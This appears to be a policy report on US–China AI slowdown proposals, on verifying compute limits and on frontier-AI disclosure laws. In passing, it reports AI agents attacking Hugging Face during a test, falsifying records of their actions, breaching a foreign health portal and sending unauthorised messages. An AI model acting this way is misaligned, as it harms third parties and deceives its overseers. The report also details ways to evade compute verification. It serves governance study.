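If both countries must stop at the same level of capability, the leader gets there first and the follower later catches up. If both stop on the same day or slow down by the same proportion, the follower stays behind. The objection that a limit freezes the leader's advantage is therefore strong against immediate halts and speed limits, but weak against red lines and conditional treaties.

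MIRI's draft is especially awkward because it would let American companies keep using models they trained with far more than 10²⁴ operations but forbid Chinese companies to train such models. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which might make up for some of this disadvantage.

Nuclear diplomacy shows that countries sometimes accept a lasting disadvantage. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, while five states kept theirs. In return, the countries without weapons received help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. But India, which could build a bomb and strongly wanted one, refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory. China's position in AI is much closer to India's than to that of a country with no nuclear programme.

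The New Indian Express argues that Amodei's plan uses the wrong means to influence the follower in the AI race. It cites a model of the race, apparently the one by Roussel and colleagues, in which the follower stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. By the newspaper's count, Amodei's essay spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Sharing more evidence would probably help, but China may also want a tangible concession. The South China Morning Post article suggests replacing American chip controls with rules on computing power that apply equally to both countries, which seems the concession most likely to interest Beijing.

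Companies can raise the same objection. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. A common limit on the pace of development could help it keep its lead. Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, so his argument is mainly a reason for governments to set the limits instead of the leading company.

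### Would a limit waste the leader's advantage?

American officials have the opposite worry, that by accepting a limit they would give up a lead they could use to make AI safe on their own terms. This worry is reasonable when the proposal is a ceiling that lets China catch up or a joint laboratory.

But with its current lead, the United States can gain at most about half a year by slowing down alone. Amodei wants an extra year or two, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the work will take many years. Either would require a much longer US lead or China's cooperation.

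In an essay about AI leadership, Anthropic calls for tighter chip controls and action against distillation so that democracies can establish a "commanding lead" by 2028. Brundage and Werner reply that a world in which only the United States has very advanced AI is contrary to the nature of the technology. They point out that DeepSeek's R1 outperformed several leading American models with a fraction of the computing power.

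Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, prefers that the United States pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. Pausing first would address the Chinese suspicion that Americans want only others to stop, but it would also use up the American lead quickly. The negotiations that produced the first American and Soviet missile limits took two and a half years, about five times as long as the present American lead. A shorter pause might still leave time to agree on something simpler, such as common tests.

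### Will better algorithms defeat the limits?

A limit on training operations weakens as researchers learn to get more from each operation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. The table applies this rate to a model that needs 10²⁶ operations when states sign an agreement. The last column shows how small an unmonitored cluster would have to be to train models no more capable than 16 H100s could train at the start.

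| Years after signing | Operations needed for the same model | Equivalent of the 16-chip limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 0.07 |

After a little over four years, a developer could train this model without exceeding the 10²⁴ limit. Governments could lower the limits every year to compensate, but by the third year they would have to monitor individual chips. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

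Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as training. If this reduced the yearly improvement from a factor of three to a factor of 1.3 (an invented figure), the 10²⁴ limit would last about 17 years instead of four. They dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They think the rule is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

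That argument has weakened since they made it in November 2025. If AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, as Amodei reports, interviews with human researchers will reveal less of it. Scher and colleagues also warned that once someone has trained a model that can substantially automate AI development, governments will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Their draft concentrates on training, so it may already need much more intrusive rules.

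Red lines and conditional treaties avoid the problem by limiting what a model does, however few operations were used to train it. But they depend on tests, which have their own weaknesses. A sensible compromise would be to use a threshold of training operations only to decide which models need close examination, and to revise it regularly. The EU's AI Act does something similar. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk and needs extra safeguards, and it allows the European Commission to change that threshold as the technology improves.

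## How compliance could be checked

A developer that announces it trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations has disclosed a figure that may be false. Verification requires someone with no reason to trust the developer, such as a rival government's inspector, to check the figure. States could already spot a very large data centre from space and question the people who work there. An outsider would find it much harder to establish what the chips inside are computing, and nobody has yet shown that this can be done at full scale against a government that wants to cheat.

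### Four things to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four checks:

1. The developer describes its declared work truthfully. It really trained the model it says it trained, in the way it says.
2. The declared work obeys the rules. For example, the model passed a required safety test.
3. Known data centres do no large undeclared work.
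4. There are no large hidden data centres.

A party that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so even a perfect audit of declared training does little good if that party also has a secret site. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle cover all four checks, so if one fails, another may still reveal the violation.

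*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) presents a way to work out afterwards what a chip helped to train. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes how inspectors might examine data centres and chip factories. Researchers have since tested some of the equipment involved, mostly in 2026.

### Satellites and power records

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so its cooling equipment often reveals what the building is. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that a site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW). It needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

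Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in a set of satellite images and missed every smaller one. They base their threshold of 10,000 chips on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But a government trying to hide a site can also make it harder to detect, so Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of even 100,000 chips.

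Power records have similar limits, and an inspector needs the other country's electricity companies to hand them over. A steady load of 10 MW stands out, but it could belong to a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Neither satellites nor power records show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering questions with an existing one.

A state could also build underground or under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a hidden underwater site could support a training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions. Satellites would probably detect the construction, but a finished site would be much harder to find. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers. They point out that few companies have experience building underwater data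 centres, so a government that hired one would have to rely on its employees to keep the project secret.

### Counting chips

Inspectors may find it easier to track chips than to search for buildings. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that states report the location and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and keep the most powerful ones only in places such as data centres and storage sites. Inspectors would look for large numbers of chips anywhere else. China would have to admit inspectors to its chip factories, because otherwise it could make chips without reporting them.

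Many chips are already in use. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect that governments could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. One per cent of those would be enough for a hidden site with 10,000 chips.

A newer method checks a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its own cryptographic key, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

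*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that this method would first appear on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It also notes that a US House committee unanimously approved a bill in March 2026 that would require location checks on exported AI chips. The bill is meant to catch smugglers, but the same equipment could help verify a treaty. A location check doesn't show what a chip is doing, and a disconnected chip won't reply, though the missing reply would give inspectors a reason to go and look.

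### Inspections and training records

At a declared data centre, inspectors could compare the chips' identifiers with the register and read their activity logs. They would need to check only a sample of the chips. If 1% of the chips at a site had taken part in a forbidden training run, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, even if the site had 100,000 chips. But this works only if each chip keeps a record that its owner cannot alter.

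Shavit's design would create such a record in four steps:

1. From time to time, the chip's built-in software saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory and computes a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model.
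3. Inspectors collect hashes from randomly chosen chips, and the developer matches each one to a transcript.
4. The two sides securely rerun parts of the transcript to check that this training would really have produced the saved snapshot.

A snapshot that matches no transcript is evidence of a secret training run. Shavit acknowledged that many AI chips already sold lacked the necessary security features and the design could not detect small training runs. Baker and colleagues add that a developer might forge a transcript for training that never took place, so inspectors would need further tests to catch forgeries.

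The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a cruder solution, which would require owners to switch off any group of chips if inspectors cannot tell what it is doing. Confirming that chips are off is much easier than confirming what they are doing. At sites important to national security, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners.

### Devices that watch the chips

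Nvidia's H100 already contains counters for operations, memory use and power, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In principle, a chip could use such data to produce a signed record of the work it has done. But the chip's owner may try to tamper with the chip, and Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' hardware. A flaw built into a chip may be impossible to repair, so inspectors might have to ask for millions of chips to be replaced. In 2025, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that secure on-chip tracking was at least two years away.

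Separate devices avoid some of these problems. A network tap copies a sample of the data that chips exchange, and inspectors can compare the sample with the declared work. Governments could add simple taps to existing data centres, but a tap that captured everything would require new networking hardware. It would also have to be secure enough that neither side could use it for spying.

Sensors outside the chip reveal less but are harder for its owner to deceive. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and built a detector using only recordings of permitted work. The detector caught all 188 episodes in which Kimpson hid training among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in nearly nine hours of permitted work. Kimpson also describes two other 2026 tests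 of software that had learned to recognise training. The software was 97% or 98% accurate in ordinary conditions but caught fewer than half of the samples in some disguised runs. In one of those tests, a second method restored detection to at least 98%.

Kimpson's detector needs a recording known to contain only permitted work for comparison, which is a serious weakness. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed the hardest case of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording. The experiment also used only one chip, a very small model, and disguises that were not designed to fool this detector.

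Using power readings to measure how much work a chip has done is harder still. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that some operations use much less energy than others. A cheat can do the declared work in a way that uses less energy, then use the energy saved for hidden work without raising the total. On Nvidia A100 chips, this could hide work equal to at least 41% of the chip's capacity. If inspectors could rerun the declared work under known conditions, the maximum fell to about 6%. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same researchers simulated a power meter for a whole facility. Kimpson reports that their method found training hidden among declared use, but a real data centre may be messier than a simulation.

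### People who would have to keep quiet

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Baker and colleagues note that OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models, and that such lists leave out many other people who might notice a violation. If 300 people knew about a violation and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. If a government confined the secret to 20 trusted people with a 0.2% chance each, the chance of a report would fall to 4%. The individual chances are invented, and real employees influence one another, but the example shows why anyone cheating would keep the group small.

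Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has declared and meet inspectors regularly in private. If everyone attends such meetings, a whistleblower doesn't attract attention by asking for one. Inspectors could limit their questions to the treaty so that employees don't have to reveal other secrets. Rewards and anonymous reporting might help too, though a government's promise to protect whistleblowers means little if that government is cheating. Whistleblowing, like interviews with researchers, will become less effective if AI systems take over more of the research.

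Intelligence agencies can recruit sources and intercept messages without the other government's consent. But they may be unable to share their evidence without exposing how they got it, which makes an accusation easy to deny.

### A limit of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the level above which a US executive order once required developers to report. Nvidia gives the H100 a peak speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of this, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. One chip then performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, and reaching the limit would take about 2.9 million chip-days. Nvidia's newer B200 is a little over twice as fast, so a violator using it would need less than half as many chip-days.

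The table also shows the limit of 10²⁴ operations from the draft by Scher and colleagues.

| H100s at the site | Power | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Would satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 7 hours | Very likely, unless the owner hides it well |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 290 days | 3 days | Probably, unless the owner hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 29 days | Probably not |
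| 100 | 0.1 MW | 80 years | 290 days | Almost certainly not |

At the higher limit, a small hidden site is almost useless, because its model would be years out of date by the time the site broke the rule. A violator would need about 10,000 chips to break it within a year, and satellites have a reasonable chance of finding a site of that size. At the lower limit, a site with 1,000 chips could break the rule in a month. A strict limit is therefore much harder to verify than a loose one, and better algorithms will push governments to tighten any limit.

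A party that cheats could spread 10,000 chips over ten sites, although slow connections between them would probably make training less efficient. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of finding a single large site but only a 5% chance of finding each small one. If these chances are independent, the probability of finding at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But if the chance for each small site is 21%, the probability is about 90%, the same as for the single large site. Splitting the chips also does little to evade a chip register or whistleblowers, because the same number of chips is unaccounted for and at least as many people know about them.

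A developer could instead split the run over time. It might stop at 6 × 10²⁵ operations, save the model, and later train it for another 6 × 10²⁵, calling that a separate project. Each run is below the limit, but training the finished model has taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The treaty would have to count all the operations that went into a model, including those used for any earlier model it was built on. Shavit's transcripts would help because they would show that the second run started from the saved model.

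A secret training run might be easiest to hide in a declared data centre. If such a site had 100,000 H100s and the percentages that Kimpson and colleagues found for A100s applied there too, hidden work using 41% of capacity would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. That is roughly as fast as an open run, because chips in ordinary use leave more than half of their capacity idle. Hidden work using 6% would take about 200 days. An annual inspection could miss the 29-day run until long after the model was finished, and restraint depends on discovering cheating soon enough to respond. Continuous monitoring of declared sites is therefore at least as important as searching for secret ones.

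### Three arms-control precedents

The SALT I agreements of 1972 relied on each side's own satellites and other surveillance, with no inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with this surveillance or deliberately conceal what it was meant to check. They froze the number of long-range missile launchers, because satellites could count silos and submarines, but did not limit warheads, which satellites could not see inside a missile. Both countries then fitted more warheads to their missiles. A treaty that limited only the number of large data centres would have the same weakness, because developers could do more with each one. But the promise not to conceal is worth copying. If the parties agreed not to build AI data centres underground or under water, finding one would be enough to show a violation, regardless of how its chips were used.

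Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and allowed inspections at short notice. For 13 years, American inspectors also monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored one in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans could X-ray containers leaving the factory. They could tell the two missiles apart without blueprints, and AI inspectors might similarly learn to recognise forbidden training without seeing the model.

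Factory monitoring under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Inspections could keep the treaty working for years, but not permanently. Deleting an AI model is also harder to confirm than destroying a missile, because the developer may have kept a copy.

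The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much of the programme's scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain. From outside, a factory that makes anthrax for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines, just as a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like any other. The Soviet case is also a reason not to rely too heavily on whistleblowers, since so many people kept the secret for so long.

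### Access to weights and training processes

Chatham House argues that enforceable agreements are politically untenable at present, partly because China "cannot accept" outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. China has reasons to refuse, since it would not want rivals to copy its best models, and training records might confirm American allegations about banned chips or distillation. But American developers would be just as reluctant to show their weights to Chinese inspectors.

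China is very unlikely to let foreigners copy the weights of its best closed models or read the training code freely, though this is probably not impossible. It has accepted hundreds of international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, some of them at commercial chemical plants with secrets of their own. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many models, though not usually the full details of how they trained them.

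How much access inspectors need depends on the rule. To check a limit on training operations, inspectors mainly need to know how many chips there are and how heavily the chips are used. Satellites, chip registers and power sensors can provide much of this information without anyone seeing the model's weights, although power readings become far more precise if inspectors can also have the declared work rerun. Checking a rule against models that can help make a biological weapon requires testing the model itself.

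Baker and colleagues describe a way for inspectors to test a model or check how it was trained without learning the developer's secrets. The inspectors would supply a small group of computers and guard them against tampering. The developer would control the room, block outside connections and search people as they left. It would load the model and training records onto the computers, which would run the tests or repeat part of the training. Only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", would leave the room. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up 16 trillion bits. A thousand pass-or-fail answers take up only 1,000 bits, too few for inspectors to smuggle out a useful part of the model.

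They would also have to make sure the developer had loaded the right model, not a harmless substitute. Shavit's hashes could help by linking the model in the room to snapshots from the developer's chips.

Some of the technology exists. Chips with a feature called Confidential Computing protect data while a program is using it. The UK AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot of confidential safety tests with two willing partners, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related security technology, according to Baker and colleagues, so neither Washington nor Beijing should yet trust such chips with its most valuable model. They could first try the guarded room on an open Chinese model, since a leak would do no harm if the model is already public.

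## What developers must disclose today, and to whom

Several governments already require developers to disclose facts about their most capable models, though treaty inspections are still a distant prospect. These rules, called transparency requirements, mainly serve the public and the government that made them. A rival government learns little beyond what the developer publishes.

### Audience and content

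A developer can disclose information about its safety plan, test results, incidents or training compute, and in principle could also hand over a model's weights. The recipient can be the public, its home government, independent evaluators or foreign governments. Two people who both want "transparency" may therefore want quite different things.

Some disclosures are much riskier than others, depending on what is shared and with whom. Publishing a safety plan has little downside for a company, while publishing a model's weights lets anyone run it without its safeguards. Detailed results from testing a model on pathogens are useful to a government biologist but dangerous if made public. An incident report has to be sent abroad to be useful to a foreign hospital.

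People arguing about transparency often misunderstand each other because they have different information or different recipients in mind. If one person wants companies to publish their safety plans and another replies that China would steal the model weights, they haven't yet disagreed, because they are talking about different information. Anyone who argues for or against transparency should say what would be disclosed and to whom.

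### California, New York and Illinois

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. New York and Illinois have adopted the same two thresholds.

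A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, including how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why.

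Developers must publish the public report when they release a model, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The law separately requires large developers to send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another "reasonable schedule".

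Under the law, each developer writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules. Because the law doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach, a cautious company that misses one of its own strict limits risks a fine, while a company with vague limits can comply easily.

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report an incident. Lawmakers dropped the independent audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE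 Act)*.

Illinois included both. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that the governor signed the law on 6 July despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state rules for AI developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require that they be read on its premises, without notes or copies. This arrangement is a simple version of the guarded room that Baker and colleagues proposed for treaty inspectors.

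Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification. The move is modest, because the auditor checks whether the developer obeyed the law and followed its own framework, not whether its models are safe, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (October 2026) proposes that an industry body or a government agency choose and pay the auditor instead.

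The three laws effectively set a national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), because developers will offer the same models in these states as everywhere else. That is plausible for the largest companies, but a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell yet could train a frontier model without publishing a safety framework. It would still have to report serious incidents, though all three laws limit fines to large developers.

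### Which incidents a developer must report

The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It is any of the following:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or takes a copy, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.
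3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

California therefore requires developers to report loss of control only after someone has died or been hurt, unless the damage is enormous or the model deceived its developer. That requirement does not cover most of what happened in the summer of 2026.

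Nobody is known to have been injured in the attack on Hugging Face, and there is no evidence of damage near $1 billion, so the first three definitions don't fit. The fourth might, because some agents made small falsifications in the records of their actions during a hacking test, not a test of deception. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that small falsifications don't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the state's lawyers could argue that 700 agents attacking a company together do. If the fourth definition applied, California's 15-day period would have started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected the attack to its agents, and ended on 4 August. A 72-hour deadline would have ended on 23 July.

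The breach of the Australian health portal is a clearer case. The agent got into a foreign government's system, yet none of the three laws would have required a report unless the agent also deceived OpenAI.

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), recommends a common 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A shorter deadline is useful, but only for events that developers must report. The article's proposed definition of an incident would probably help more, because it includes harmful autonomous cyberattacks and behaviour outside intended limits, even if nobody is injured. But models often go outside their intended limits, so a small state office could receive more trivial reports than it can read.

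All three states keep incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. California and Illinois allow officials to pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government. New York's law uses the vaguer phrase "other governmental entities", which might or might not include foreign ones.

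### The European Union

The EU's AI Act normally applies its systemic-risk duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

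The Act's code of practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply, and it defines "undue delay" in days. Signatories have two days to report that their model was involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights. They have ten days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

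The five-day rule fits an attack like July's much better than the American definitions do. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the EU market, so a developer could dispute whether the Act covers agents in an internal test.

The Commission can also impose far larger fines than the states can. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would risk up to $600 million under the AI Act and $1 million for a first violation in any of the three American states. The state fines would be a minor expense for such a company, and bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

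The European Commission is entitled to more information from American AI developers than the US government is. Its AI Office, which supervises developers' models, can ask how much compute they used, and companies that have signed the EU's code of practice send it a detailed safety report on each model. The Commission may also evaluate a model itself and request access to source code. Confidentiality rules limit what it can share, so this information doesn't automatically reach Australia's government, and is even less likely to reach China's.

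### China

China's main rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, as almost any popular chatbot could, its provider must complete a security assessment and file the service's algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

Matt Sheehan recalls on ChinaTalk that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out the first approvals. Those approvals were essentially licences, but the process has since become more like registration. Developers still submit test results and give officials access to the model, but historically they have not had to hand over the weights.

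A 2024 technical document that guides the assessments lists 31 risks, eight of them violations of "core socialist values" such as inciting subversion or separatism. The others include discrimination, unfair business practices and breaches of privacy, but not loss of control. Political risks make up about a quarter of the list, but companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on political and social content, according to Sheehan. The required tests don't cover hacking ability, although the regulator recently made the developer MiniMax add safeguards against malicious code.

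According to Lee and Hedlin, China's Cyberspace Administration has recently required safety testing, ways to trace models and protection against loss of control. Officials have also visited laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models. In October 2026 the Communist Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, called for risk warnings and emergency-response systems, but VOA notes that they left government agencies to write the specific duties.

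| Rule | Who is covered | What they disclose | Deadline for incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Public framework and model reports; confidential incident reports and summaries of internal risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
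| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same thresholds, for models developed or used in the state | As in California, plus the company's main owners | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
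| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Notification, technical documents and incident reports to the Commission | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's generative AI rules (since August 2023) | Public services that could influence opinion | Security assessment, algorithm filing and test results, before launch | None specific to AI; general cybersecurity rules set deadlines of hours | Correction orders, suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

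### Voluntary measures in Washington

No federal law or regulation specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, as Lee and Hedlin point out. President Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful systems to share some safety test results, but Trump rescinded the order. The federal government has since relied on three sets of voluntary measures, which differ in what developers disclose and to whom.

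In June 2026 Trump signed an order telling agencies to design a scheme for testing models before release. According to the GCSP article, developers would voluntarily give officials up to 30 days of access, mainly to check for cybersecurity dangers, and the order rejects mandatory licensing. MacCarthy, however, describes an unofficial licensing system. Officials may therefore see more than the order suggests, but without published rules outsiders cannot tell what companies must disclose.

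In the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies promised internal oversight, independent assessments and monitoring by their boards. According to Lee and Hedlin, the Accord doesn't require them to report incidents to a regulator. VOA reports that it specifies no penalties.

Embedded evaluators, which Amodei promised at Anthropic and Sam Altman then promised at OpenAI, may be the most revealing measure. They could see test results and incidents before the company decided what to publish, and at OpenAI they might have heard about the agents' unauthorised messages in late May. How useful they would be to anyone else depends on whether they may publish a warning that the company dislikes. OpenAI could redact the outside investigation of the July attack, and a company can withdraw a voluntary promise.

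Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force, on 4 October 2026 and gave it until 1 February 2027 to recommend what the government should do about AI. That October, it was developing ways for the government to receive reports of security breaches, cyberattacks and other incidents. It is unclear whether it has since proposed any reporting rules. It has no regulatory power, so it cannot impose them itself.

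Congress could impose such rules but had not done so by October, when the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act were both stalled, according to Lee and Hedlin. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had also published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. A federal law could reduce disclosure, because California's law does not apply where federal law overrides it, and a weak national rule could replace stronger state ones.

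Someone also has to read and check the reports. The main US federal testing agency has an annual budget of $15 million, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million, even though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

### What governments still cannot see

The table shows what different audiences will be entitled to learn about a large American developer from 2028 if current laws remain in force. It applies to a developer that sells its models in the EU and has signed the code of practice.

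| | The public | American state agencies | Illinois auditor | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Redacted version | Redacted version | Full version | Full version |
| Test results | Summary at each release | The same, plus summaries of internal risk | Whatever the audit needs | Detailed report on each model |
| Incidents | Anonymised yearly summary | The most serious | Whatever the audit needs | Serious incidents |
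| Training compute | At most, that it exceeded 10²⁶ operations | At most, that it exceeded 10²⁶ operations | Whatever the audit needs | Amount used, on request |
| Weights | Nothing | Nothing | No copy | No copy, but officials may test the model |

A Chinese official can see only the information in the first column, apart from what spies can find. An American official who wants to know about a Chinese model is in a similar position but usually has less to read, because Chinese developers have published safety results for few of their releases. If the model's weights are open, the official can examine them, but they don't reveal what went wrong during the developer's testing.

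Some models may fall outside these rules because their developers used compute efficiently. DeepSeek-R1, for example, falls below even the European threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk, but the American states have no such power.

In China the problem is partly organisational. The government has broad authority over its technology companies, but Lee and Hedlin note that no single specialised body is responsible for AI safety. The Cyberspace Administration shares supervision with two ministries, the state planning commission and other agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the best-qualified people work at private research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records. One such institute, Concordia, has worked with the developer Z.ai on a scheme that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers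 can release green models in full, must stage or restrict the release of yellow ones, and must hold red ones for review. Regulators could use the scheme as a starting point.

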